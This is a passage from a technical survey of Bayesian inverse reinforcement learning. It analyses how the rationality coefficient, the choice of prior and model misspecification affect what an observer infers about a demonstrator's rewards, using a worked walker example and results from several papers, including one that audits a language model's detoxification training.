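According to the theorem, this holds for every way of combining the losses in different states into a norm, but the argument considers each state separately, so it covers the sum of the losses but not, for example, the largest loss. Suppose two reward functions, A and B, are equally probable. At one fork, left is better by 1.1 under A and right is better by 1 under B. At a second fork, left is better by 1.1 under B and right is better by 1 under A. The mean reward favours left at both forks, and going left at both loses 1 at one of them whichever reward function is true. Going left at the first fork and right at the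 second loses nothing under A, but under B it loses 1 at the first fork and 1.1 at the second. This raises the expected total loss from 1 to 1.05 but lowers the expected largest loss from 1 to 0.55.

The mean and the maximum respond differently to β. For the walker's 16 evenings out of 20 and a uniform prior on gaps between −1 and 1, they are:

| β | Most probable gap | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
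| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

At β = 0.1, the evidence is weak and the posterior is almost flat. The posterior mean stays near the prior mean of zero, but even a slight slope puts the maximum at the boundary. With the Gaussian prior, the mean and the maximum are much closer because the posterior has a rounded peak near its centre.

The prior can also make the posterior maximum useless. For planning problems, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta prior, whose density is infinite at a reward of 0 and at R_max. The posterior density is also infinite there at any finite β, so the maximum lies at these extremes whatever the demonstrator did, though the posterior mean still depends on the demonstrations.

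Choi and Kim prefer the most probable reward function to the posterior mean, because the mean also averages over reward functions that contradict the behaviour. In their example, five states lie in a row, and the true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. The demonstrator always heads right. Although the prior is centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean stays at the left end once there. The optimal policy for the most probable reward function heads right from every state.

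This objection depends on β. Choi and Kim show that linear inequalities define the set of reward functions under which a policy is optimal, so the average of any reward functions in the set is also in the set. As β goes to infinity, all the posterior probability falls within this set, and the demonstrator's policy is therefore optimal under the posterior mean. The problem arises when β is low enough to leave substantial probability on reward functions outside the set.

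Experiments have not settled whether the mean or the maximum is better. Choi and Kim report that the maximum was consistently better on their grids, but their results support this only for the Gaussian prior. With a uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights in all four problems where they tested both, and its policy was better in one. In the smallest problem, which had 36 weights, the mean was 3.27 from the true weights and the maximum was 4.45 away, while guessing zero for every weight would have been about 1.9 away. The uniform prior allowed each weight to range from −1 to 1, which included values far larger than the typical true weight, since the true weights had a standard deviation of only about 0.32.

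In Brown and colleagues' 2020 Atari experiments, policies trained on the mean reward scored higher in three of five games. The largest relative difference was in the driving game Enduro, with 488 points against 135.

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested policies for the mean reward in random gridworlds with Gaussian rewards and demonstrators with β = 2. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal, the policy for the mean of a closely sampled posterior scored 75 under the true reward function. Averaged over the posterior, the same policy scored 112, while the policy that is optimal under the true reward function scored 64. This is consistent with Theorem 3, which guarantees the best average over the posterior but not the best result under the true reward function. Changing β or the prior changes the posterior, and so can change which policy has the best average.

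### Does a narrow posterior mean less ambiguity?

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to infer what a language model's training has taught it to favour. For each prompt, they take one completion from a baseline model and one from a version trained to produce less toxic text. They treat the trained model's completion as the preferred one, with probability

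1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·Δφ))

Here Δφ is the difference between the two completions' features, which come from the language model's internal representations. The reward weights are θ, and the fixed coefficient α plays the role of β. The prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀.

Bou and colleagues interpret the width of the posterior as the degree of ambiguity about the reward function. They measure it by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, the log-determinant was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five rounds, each using the previous posterior as its prior. Accuracy on pairs barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.2%. Bou and colleagues conclude that the sequential updates effectively eliminate the ambiguity.

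The log-determinant depends on the units of the reward. Halving α and doubling σ₀ leaves every prediction unchanged but doubles the standard deviation of every weight, which adds about 1.39 per weight to the log-determinant. Llama-3.2-1B's internal representations have 2,048 dimensions, so with one weight per dimension the log-determinant would rise by about 2,839, more than three times the size of the reported −897. Changing α alone also changes the posterior's width. For the walker, the posterior standard deviation of the gap was 0.91 at β = 0.2 and 0.11 at β = 5.

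Comparing the posterior with the prior removes the dependence on units, but a narrowing posterior would still be weak evidence. In the approximation that Bou and colleagues use, the best-fitting variance of a weight after a round satisfies

1 / new variance = 1 / old variance + α² × Σ E[p(1 − p)] × (Δφ)²

where the sum runs over the pairs in the round, Δφ is the difference in that weight's feature, and p is the predicted probability of the preferred completion. The added term is never negative, so the variance cannot grow. Bou and colleagues treat a widening posterior as a warning of conflicting data, but when the fitting works properly this model cannot produce one. Randomly shuffled labels would also narrow it. In fact, p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so a walker who took the park on 10 evenings out of 20 would leave a narrower posterior than one who took it on 16. At β = 1 and σ = 1, the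 standard deviations are 0.41 and 0.46.

Another problem with comparing one round to five is that exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts. The fall from −196 to −897 must therefore come from additional data or from the approximate fitting, not from the sequential procedure itself.

A narrow posterior can also be wrong. Bajgar and colleagues checked how often 90% intervals contained the true reward in their gridworlds. Their own method's intervals contained it in 90% of states, but those of AVRIL, an earlier method, contained it in only 52%. They could check this because they had generated the rewards themselves. The same check can't be run on the weights of a language model's reward function, which have no known true values.

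Bou and colleagues' other tests are better evidence that the inferred rewards are useful. In these tests, they trained the baseline model on each round's posterior mean reward. The rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the original training signal, but the reward from round one led the model to write incoherent fragments. The reward's scale can matter here too, because the training also penalises departures from the baseline model. Doubling the rewards halves that penalty's relative strength, unless the rewards are rescaled before training.

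Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, and the variance of the inferred reward also helped to identify the resulting completions. The variance scored between 0.86 and 0.88 on this test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a toxicity classifier scored less than 0.6. Halving α and doubling σ₀ would multiply all these variances by four without changing their order, so this result does not depend on the units of reward.

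## Does a noisy demonstrator reveal more than a perfect one?

If the walker never makes mistakes and prefers the park, one evening rules out every reward function that ranks the road higher. Further evenings add almost nothing, because the walker would take the park every time whether it was better by 0.1 or by 10. A walker who sometimes takes the road is a less reliable guide to which route is better. But they take the road less often the more they lose by doing so, so the observer can use that frequency to measure how strongly they prefer the park.

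### What perfect choices leave open

Cao and colleagues consider the limit where the weight on the demonstrator's entropy bonus, 1/β, goes to zero. The demonstrator then maximises reward alone, and the observer can learn only which actions are best. If each state has a single best action, a reward of 1 for that action in every state and 0 for all others makes the behaviour optimal, and so does a reward of 1,000 in place of 1. Cao and colleagues also let the positive number differ from state to state, but then the behaviour isn't always optimal. For example, if the observed action keeps the demonstrator in a state where it gets a reward of 0.001, and another action leads to a state where it gets a reward of 100, a patient demonstrator would take the other action.

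In the earlier example with 100 states and 4 actions, a noisy policy left 100 of the 400 rewards free. A perfect policy gives only 300 inequalities, one for each action the demonstrator does not choose. These inequalities rule out some reward functions, but all 400 rewards can still vary within the region that remains.

A Bayesian observer who watches a perfect walker keep taking the park never changes the odds between reward functions in that region. R_mild, which puts the park 0.1 ahead, and R_strong, which puts it 2 ahead, stay at even odds. But if the walker has β = 1, ten evenings typically give odds of about 47 to 1 in favour of R_mild if it is true, and about 18 to 1 in favour of R_strong if that is true.

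### Measuring a preference by its mistakes

Suppose the observer knows β and wants to estimate the gap d between the two routes. The walker takes the better route with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)). If they take it on k evenings out of n, the log-likelihood is

k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to d is β(k − np), so it peaks where the predicted share p equals the observed share k/n. How sharply it peaks depends on how fast the slope changes, which is nβ²p(1 − p). Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information. In a long record, the standard error of the estimated gap is about one divided by its square root. Dividing by d and writing x for βd gives the relative error:

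relative error ≈ 1 / √( n x² p(1 − p) )

When x is larger, a given percentage change in the gap shifts the log odds more, which helps the observer. But mistakes are also rarer, and an observer who sees none cannot estimate their rate. The two effects balance where x × tanh(x/2) = 2, at x ≈ 2.4. The walker then takes the better route about 92% of the time.

| β × gap | Takes the better route | Majority of 5 evenings is right | Relative error in the gap after 20 evenings | Evenings needed for a 10% error |
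|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 72% | 92% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88% | 50% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 99.5% | 34% | 230 |
| 6 | 99.8% | over 99.99% | 75% | 1,130 |
| 10 | 99.995% | over 99.99% | 332% | 22,000 |

An observer who only wants to know which route is better should always prefer a more rational walker. But an observer who wants to estimate the size of the gap learns more from a walker who errs on one evening in twelve than from one who errs on one in four hundred. With unlimited data, the observer could still determine the gap at any finite β, but the number of evenings needed grows almost exponentially as β increases. At x = 20, estimating the gap with a 10% error would take about 120 million evenings.

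The formula is only a rough guide for short records. At x = 6, about 95% of twenty-evening records contain no mistakes. No finite gap fits such a record best, so the prior determines how large a gap the observer infers. The same happens in 18% of records at x = 2.4. At x = 0.5, the problem is instead that the walker takes the worse route more often than the better one in about 9% of records.

No single β suits every choice. With β = 2.4 and twenty evenings, the observer can estimate a gap of 1 to within about 34%. For a gap of 0.1, the relative error is 188%, and with a gap of 5, the walker would take the worse route only about once in 160,000 evenings. The relative error is below 50% only when x, which is β times the gap, is between about 1 and 4.7, so that the walker takes the better route between 73% and 99% of the time. The best level of noise also depends on the number of options and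 the kind of feedback.

All these figures assume that the observer knows β, since otherwise the record determines only x.

### When the size decides what is best

A robot needs to know how strong each preference is when it has to trade one against another. Suppose the walker prefers a street with a bakery to the park, and the park to the road. One new route has one stretch of the bakery street and one of the road, and another has two stretches of park. If the walker never errs, choices between single stretches cannot reveal which new route is better. If the walker sometimes errs, and the log odds are 2 for choosing the bakery street over the park and 1 for choosing the park over the road, then the reward of the route with the bakery is higher by 1/β.

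*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves a related result about people who compare short segments of behaviour. If they always prefer the segment with the larger total reward, then in some environments two reward functions with different optimal policies produce exactly the same preferences, so no method can tell them apart. The paper also notes that errors with a known structure provide information that noiseless preferences lack. For sequences of decisions, then, noise can help even when the observer only wants to find the best policy.

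### A simulation with eight kinds of irrationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested whether imperfect people can be better demonstrators than perfect ones. They simulated the people because a real person's true reward function is unknown, so the inferred reward can't be checked against it. Each kind of irrationality changes one part of a perfect planner's calculation. For example, some simulated people look only a few steps ahead, and others overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The Boltzmann-rational ones choose actions using a softmax over values that account for their own later mistakes.

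The main experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Every action led at random to one of two next states, and the discount factor was 0.99. Leaving any of three states earned a reward, and each of these three rewards could take four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. Chan and colleagues generated demonstrations of 3, 15 and 30 steps and computed the exact posterior using the correct model of the demonstrator, including the degree of irrationality.

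They scored each posterior by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function, averaged over many demonstrations. Lower scores are better. With equal priors on the 64 candidates, an observer who learned nothing would score log 64, or about 4.16, and one who always gave the true reward function a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting that beat perfect rationality when the demonstrations were long enough. The exception was prospect bias, in which people perceive gains and losses on a logarithmic scale and may weigh losses more heavily. In 30-step demonstrations, strong optimism did best. People who treated an action's possible outcomes as almost equally likely came second, and Boltzmann-rational people with β = 10 came third.

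These are the best settings of each kind, so the experiment shows that some irrationality can help, but it doesn't show that a typical amount does. Many settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones, which agrees with the calculation for the walker, where the error is large at both ends. β = 10 doesn't translate into a rate of mistakes, because the rate also depends on the differences in value between actions in each problem. The statistical tests add little, since with roughly 800,000 simulated results even a tiny difference would be significant.

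Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern on a small grid with holes to avoid and two rewards to collect. In one of their examples, a perfect planner behaves identically whether both rewards are 1 or both are 4, but a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 100 makes fewer mistakes when both are 4.

Their driving experiment shows the mechanism most clearly. A simulated driver merges into a lane between two slower cars, and the observer must infer which of four weights the driver puts on maintaining speed. The drivers differ in how many steps ahead they plan.

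| Steps planned ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

An observer who learned nothing would score log 4, or 1.386, so the driver with the longest horizon reveals almost nothing. This driver merges between the cars whatever weight it gives to speed. The short-sighted drivers do the same if speed matters little to them, but go off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. The scores fit this explanation closely. A perfect observer would score 0.693 if two of the four weights led to overtaking, and 0.824 if the split were three to one. A driver who leaves the road is a poor one to imitate, so the most informative demonstrator need not be the one a robot should copy.

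Chan and colleagues also tried a method that returns a single reward estimate for these drivers. The estimate pointed in almost the same direction as the true weights for a three-step planner (cosine similarity 0.999), but not for a seven-step planner (0.350). But they started the search at the true weights, so these figures don't show how well the method would do without that help.

### How much more informative can noise be?

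Chan and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, one action is worth θ, which may be any whole number from 1 to some maximum, and the other is worth 0. A perfect demonstrator always takes the better action, so the policy is the same for every θ and gives no information about it. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes the better action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which differs for every θ, so anyone who knew this probability exactly could work out θ. Raising the maximum adds candidates for θ, which increases the information in the noisy policy without limit.

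The proof assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly, and an observer with a finite record of choices learns much less. At β = 1, if the true θ is 1, about 36 choices typically give odds of 20 to 1 against θ = 2. If the true θ is 9, the same odds against θ = 10 require about 66,000 choices.

The answer also depends on which rewards are candidates. In this example, every candidate agrees about which action is better, so a perfect demonstrator's choices cannot distinguish between them. If the only candidates are R_park and R_road, observing a perfect walker for one evening is enough to identify the correct reward, and a noisy walker cannot do better.

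Chan and colleagues also use a proof to show why θ might be worth knowing. Suppose a robot later has to choose between a guaranteed reward of 0 and a gamble that pays θ with probability 2/7 and loses 1 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if θ is 3 or more, but has an expected value of −1/7 if θ is 2. By varying the odds, they construct a set of environments in which the robot needs the exact value of θ to act optimally in all of them. Imitating a perfect demonstrator would not prepare the robot for these choices.

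### When the observer has the wrong model

Mistakes provide information only to an observer who knows how they arise. In the same random problems, Chan and colleagues replaced the correct model of each biased person with a Boltzmann model at β = 10. This made the results much worse, by far more than the results differed between kinds of irrationality. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep the prior.

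This can happen with the walker who prefers the park but usually takes the road out of habit. Suppose they take the park on 8 evenings out of 20, and the observer starts with R_park and R_road equally likely. If the observer uses the ordinary softmax at β = 1, the odds after those evenings are 55 to 1 in favour of R_road. The log loss is 4.0, compared with 0.69 for an observer who saw none of the evenings. If the model includes the habit, the same evenings give odds of about 1,600 to 1 in favour of R_park.

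Log loss penalises confident errors heavily, so the harm from using the wrong model also depends on the assumed β. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 for the wrong model, which may account for part of the harm they measured.

In many of their tests, an observer who knew the kind of irrationality but not its degree did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of an observer who assumed that a person discounted the future too steeply when the person in fact planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. However, an observer needed a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

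Even if the demonstrator has no systematic bias, the frequency of mistakes measures a preference only if mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The walker who errs one time in ten regardless of the stakes does not meet this condition.

### Other ways to learn from imperfect behaviour

A demonstrator can also reveal the size of a preference while still learning what the options are worth. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) study a demonstrator who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. Ranking the options is easy because the demonstrator tries the better ones more often. Estimating their payoffs is harder, but possible because the demonstrator soon abandons a very bad option and keeps testing one that is almost as good as the best.

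Guo and colleagues prove that no observer can guarantee an average error below about 1 / (16√m) for an option that the demonstrator is expected to try m times. With payoffs between 0 and 1, reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes at least 39 expected tries. With two options, the observer can learn the gap between their payoffs more accurately only if the demonstrator gives up more reward. Guo and colleagues also construct estimators that match this limit, up to a constant, for two standard learning algorithms.

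Exploration alone isn't enough to reveal how rewarding each option is. Guo and colleagues describe a demonstrator that tries options at random for a fixed period and then always takes the one that gave the most reward. It loses little reward in the long run, but its random choices don't depend on the rewards, and its later choices reveal only which option did best in the random phase.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the model of mistakes with a known upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses. Suppose a walker takes the road on 30% of evenings and the park on the rest, and loses at most 0.2 an evening on average. Then the park can be better than the road by at most 0.67 (0.2 / 0.3), or the road better than the park by at most 0.29 (0.2 / 0.7). Observing a perfect walker who always takes the park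 would rule out every reward function that favours the road, but would not limit how much better the park could be.

Each additional demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible reward functions can only shrink. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough variety among the demonstrators, this set can come close to the one left by an optimal demonstrator, even if none of them is nearly optimal. They also construct cases in which a softmax-based method keeps a fixed error while the bound on their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small. But a reward function that makes all actions equally good satisfies every limit on losses, so excluding it requires further criteria. The limits are also assumptions, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function.

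### How fast does the error fall?

The calculation for the walker covers a single gap. Recent theory gives similar results for whole reward functions when the demonstrator maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. One paper uses β for the weight on the bonus, and another uses it for the smoothness of a function. Here β is still the rationality coefficient and w is the weight on the bonus, so w = 1/β.

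Many reward functions lead to the same policy, so Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it. For a single choice at β = 1 with true rewards of 1 for the park and 0 for the road, this gives 0.27 and −0.73, which preserves the gap of 1. Their method estimates the policy by maximum likelihood, multiplies its logarithm by w, and removes the part that potential shaping could account for.

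If the true policy belongs to a family with a fixed number of parameters, the average squared error falls in proportion to w²/N, apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the number of observed steps. Halving the root-mean-square error takes four times as much data. The error falls more slowly with more flexible models, such as neural networks. When a neural network has to learn the policy and the action values have smoothness s in a state space of d dimensions, the average squared error falls as N to the power −2s / (2s + d). For s = 2, halving the root-mean-square error takes eight times the data in two dimensions and 128 times in ten. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

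The factor w² seems to favour a nearly perfect demonstrator, because the error shrinks as β grows. The reason is the way the error counts each action. If the demonstrator hardly ever takes the road, a large error in the road's reward hardly affects the average. For the walker with a gap of 1 and twenty evenings, the two measures of error are:

| β | Error weighted by how often the walker takes each route | Error in the gap |
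|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

The guarantees also apply only to sufficiently long records. For the lower bound, the minimum length grows without limit as w goes to zero.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. Earlier theory for this kind of method gave a rate of 1/√n for the gap in its objective function, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The paper proves a rate of 1/n for both this gap and the squared error in the weights. If actions have predictable outcomes and the model is correct, the squared error is of order w × d / n, and no estimator can do substantially better. When outcomes are random, the upper and lower bounds may no longer match.

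Here too the measure of error gives little weight to what the demonstrator rarely reveals, because it scales each direction by the curvature of the objective. For the walker's single choice, that curvature is p(1 − p) / w. The bound also requires a minimum number of trajectories, which in this simple case grows in proportion to 1 / (p(1 − p)). That factor is about 5 when β × gap is 1, 13 when it is 2.4 and 406 when it is 6, so the guarantee for the weights applies only when the record is long enough to include some mistakes.

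The same theorem also bounds the divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the behaviour predicted from the inferred reward. In the predictable case this is of order d / n whatever w is, so an observer who only wants to predict the walker's choice at the same fork the next evening gains nothing from the walker's mistakes.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, aim at a quantity that doesn't require choosing among equivalent reward functions. They estimate how much better one policy is than another for the demonstrator. Potential shaping drops out of this comparison, so the logarithm of the observed policy can stand in for the reward. The error falls as 1/√n under their conditions, even with flexible machine-learning estimates of the policy and the environment, and the method gives confidence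 intervals.

van der Laan and colleagues set w to 1 to fix the units of reward, and they require every action to have a probability above some fixed minimum. A perfect demonstrator violates this requirement. The logarithm of a probability of zero is minus infinity, so an action that the demonstrator never takes would appear infinitely bad.

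## What goes wrong when the assumed coefficient is wrong?

A posterior computed with the wrong β looks much like a correct one because it also narrows as choices accumulate. The observer can become almost certain of a reward function that reverses the walker's preference. Whether this happens depends on if the assumed β is too high or too low, and on which reward sizes the observer considers possible.

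### Where the posterior ends up

Suppose the park is worth 1 more than the road to the walker, and the true β is 0.5. The walker then takes the park on 62.2% of evenings. The observer considers only two candidate reward functions, the true one and one in which the road is worth 0.1 more than the park.

Over a long record, the winner is the candidate whose predictions are closer to the walker's actual frequencies. Statisticians measure this closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another name for the relative entropy in Ortega and Braun's formula. If the walker takes option a with probability p(a) and a candidate predicts q(a), the divergence is

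D(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The divergence is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms. The difference between two candidates' divergences is the average change in their log odds per choice. After n choices, the log odds have changed by about n times that difference, and this change eventually outweighs any prior that gives both candidates some probability.

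| Assumed β | Park share predicted by the true reward | Park share predicted by the rival | Divergence of the true reward | Divergence of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 48.8% | 0 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 47.5% | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 45.0% | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 26.9% | 3.11 | 0.27 |

At the correct β, the true reward gains about 0.04 nats per evening, so it typically takes about 82 evenings to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor. At an assumed β of 10, the rival gains about 2.8 nats per evening. After ten evenings, the odds are typically about two trillion to one that the walker prefers the road.

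At β = 10, the rival reward predicts the walker's choices poorly, but the true reward predicts them far worse. Under the true reward, the probability that the walker takes the road on a given evening is about 1 in 22,000, but the walker actually takes it on 38% of evenings.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove the general result that if the prior gives no weight to the true distribution, the posterior concentrates near the distribution the prior allows that has the smallest divergence from the true one. The proof requires enough prior probability near that distribution, a limit on the model's complexity, and independent observations from a single distribution. Choices at one fork on different evenings meet the last condition, but the steps of one walk do not, because each step determines where the next choice takes place.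 Whole walks do meet it if they all start in the same way. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, discuss a preliminary extension to independent observations from different distributions, such as choices at a fixed series of forks.

### Too high or too low?

For a choice between two options, a short derivation shows why overestimating β is the greater risk. Let x be the true log odds of choosing the park, which is the true β times the true gap, and let p be the share of park evenings that it produces. If a candidate gives log odds of z at the assumed β, its average log-likelihood per evening is

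ℓ(z) = p z − log(1 + e^z)

This curve has a single peak at z = x and falls on both sides. Candidates that prefer the road have a negative z.

Assuming too low a β exaggerates the inferred preference but does not reverse it. The true reward then has a z between 0 and x, on the rising side of the curve. Every candidate that prefers the road is further left and therefore lower, so the true reward beats all of them on average, although a short record can still mislead the observer. A candidate with the right sign and a larger gap can beat the true reward. At an assumed β of 0.1, for example, a gap of 5 reproduces the 62.2% exactly.

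If the assumed β is too high, the true reward moves past the peak and down the other side. Once it drops to the height of the curve at z = 0, it does no better than a candidate with no preference. Beyond that point, a candidate with a slight preference for the road can beat it. For weak preferences the curve is almost a parabola around x, so the true reward reaches this height at 2x, when the assumed β is twice the true one. For stronger preferences, the curve falls more slowly on the right, and it takes a larger error:

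| True β × gap | Takes the park | Overestimate beyond which a reversed preference can win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 88.1% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.9 times |
| 5 | 99.3% | 21 times |

These are the smallest errors that can cause a reversal, because they are calculated for a rival with an extremely small gap. The rival with a gap of −0.1 overtakes the true reward when the assumed β is about 1.15, which is 2.3 times the true value.

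The reversal requires both a high β and a list of candidates that includes no small preference for the park. If the observer adds a candidate that puts the park 0.05 ahead, that candidate predicts 62.2% at β = 10 and fits the choices better than the other two. The observer then gets the size of the preference wrong but its direction right.

The argument does not always hold with more than two options. In the earlier example with a towpath, the true values were 0.1 for the park and 0 for the road and the towpath, while the rival values were 2, 2.1 and 0. Suppose the true β is 50, so the walker takes the park on 98.7% of evenings. If an observer assumes β = 1, the rival values gain about 0.2 nats per evening over the true values, even though they rank the road first. At β = 1, the true values make the three routes almost equally likely, while the rival values make the towpath unlikely and so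 give the park a higher probability.

### How wide is the wrong posterior?

Even when the posterior has the right centre, its width can be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, study models with a fixed number of parameters. With enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate. The posterior's width depends on the curvature of the assumed likelihood. The scatter of the estimate across datasets also depends on the data's actual variability, so the width and the scatter generally match only if the model is correct.

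In one example, an observer estimates the mean of a normal distribution and assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, a 95% credible interval contains the mean only about 49% of the time. If the true standard deviation is well below 1, the interval nearly always contains the mean but is much wider than necessary.

A wrong β can have both effects. Suppose the observer wants to know the value of the park, which is really 0.5. A street market makes the road worth 1 on every other evening, and on the remaining evenings it is worth 0. The observer knows these two values. By symmetry, the best-fitting value of the park is 0.5 whatever β the observer assumes. In the large-sample approximation, a hundred evenings give:

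| True β | Assumed β | Posterior standard deviation | Actual scatter of the estimate | 95% intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 99.98% |

Overestimating β makes the observer too confident, and underestimating it makes them too cautious. If the agent faced only a single choice between two options, and the gap in value between them could be any size, the posterior would have the right width but the wrong centre, because the model could match the observed share of choices exactly with a gap of the wrong size.

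The 2012 theorem requires the likelihood to be smooth. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) instead requires the log-likelihood and the log prior to be concave, meaning they never curve upwards. A softmax over whole paths has a concave log-likelihood if rewards are weighted sums of features. A softmax over Q* may not have one, because Q* includes a maximum over later actions.

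### Ghosal and colleagues' simulations

In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues tested how a wrong β affects a robot that learns from people. Their main experiments used a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner and a 10% chance that a move would go astray. The reward depended on the tile's colour. They used 1,000 candidate reward functions, all of unit length, which made the exact posterior easy to compute but fixed the scale of the rewards.

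Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with various values of β who gave a robot demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. After five pieces of feedback, the robot planned with the posterior mean reward. They measured the robot's regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for a policy no better than random.

The study compared three ways to set β. The default was always 1, the oracle used the true value, and the fitted version estimated β in a calibration phase. In that phase, the person pursued four reward functions that the robot already knew and gave five pieces of feedback for each. The estimates differed from the true values by about 0.05 on average.

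Fitting the rationality coefficient worked about as well as using the oracle. The default coefficient did much worse when people were noisier than it implied, but added little regret when they were more reliable. These results are averages over ten random reward functions and two seeds.

The unit length of the rewards may explain part of the damage. As with the walker's two unit-length weights, an observer who assumes too high a β can explain erratic behaviour only with nearly equal rewards, here about 0.5 each or about −0.5 each. Each extra step adds to the total reward if the rewards are positive and subtracts from it if they are negative, so a robot that chose the wrong sign would either wander or hurry.

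Underestimating β increased the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards, but not regret. Ghosal and colleagues point out that adding a constant to a reward function can move it far from the true one without changing behaviour. Averaging may also contribute, because every candidate has length 1 but the mean of a widely spread posterior is shorter. This increases the squared error even if the mean points in the right direction.

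### Biased demonstrators

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases, following the approach of Chan and colleagues. These people applied a softmax with β = 1 to distorted values. Myopic people discounted the future too steeply. People with an extremal bias focused on the most intense moments and, in the strongest version of the bias, cared only about the highest reward at any point on the route. The simulations also included optimists and pessimists.

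The default again used β = 1, the fitted version used the β that best described the biased person, and the oracle was now given the bias itself. For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and the extremal bias but made little difference under optimism. For people who were both myopic and extremal, the average regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the results do not clearly separate the fitted β from the oracle.

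Ghosal and colleagues also changed the default coefficient for myopic demonstrators. Results with the default moved closer to those of the other two methods when it was lowered to 0.5 and got worse when it was raised to 5. Fitting the coefficient also helped with myopic comparisons but made little difference for emergency stops. In a three-lane driving simulator, where the reward depended on crashes and lane choice, fitting helped with both myopic and extremal drivers.

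The best-fitting β was calculated for each candidate reward function, with unlimited data, to find out why fitting fails for some biases. For myopic people, it barely changed between reward functions, so a value from the calibration phase still applied afterwards. For optimists, it varied much more.

However, a stable β was not enough to identify the true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues also measured the divergence between a biased person's policy and the softmax policy for each candidate reward function. At a discount factor of 0.1, a myopic person's policy was close to the softmax policies for nearly every candidate. An extremely optimistic or pessimistic person's policy was about equally far from all of them. In both cases, no β could single out the true reward function. The myopic case also shows that a good fit to behaviour does not guarantee a good estimate of the reward.

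### Which question should the robot ask?

If the robot can choose between kinds of feedback, β also affects which kind it requests. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the expected information from the best question of each of three kinds, assuming the same β for all of them. Demonstrations were the most informative at high β, but comparisons were more informative at low β, even though a comparison offers only two options.

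Their explanation uses a small artificial example, restated here for the walker. Suppose the observer wants to know whether the walker prefers parks or roads, and 22 routes lead home. If the walker prefers parks, the all-park route is worth 1 and the all-road route is worth −1. Ten mixed routes are worth 0.1 each, and the other ten are worth −0.1 each. If the walker prefers roads, every value has the opposite sign.

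At β = 1, a walker free to choose any route takes a mixed one 87% of the time, and seeing that choice changes the odds by a factor of only 1.22. Asking the walker to choose between the all-park and all-road routes changes the odds by a factor of 7.4, whichever they choose. At β = 10, the free walker takes their favourite pure route 99.9% of the time, so asking has almost no advantage over watching. A demonstration is better when the observer doesn't know what to ask about. If the walker mainly cares about hills, a question about parks and roads reveals little, but a free choice of route could reveal the interest in hills.

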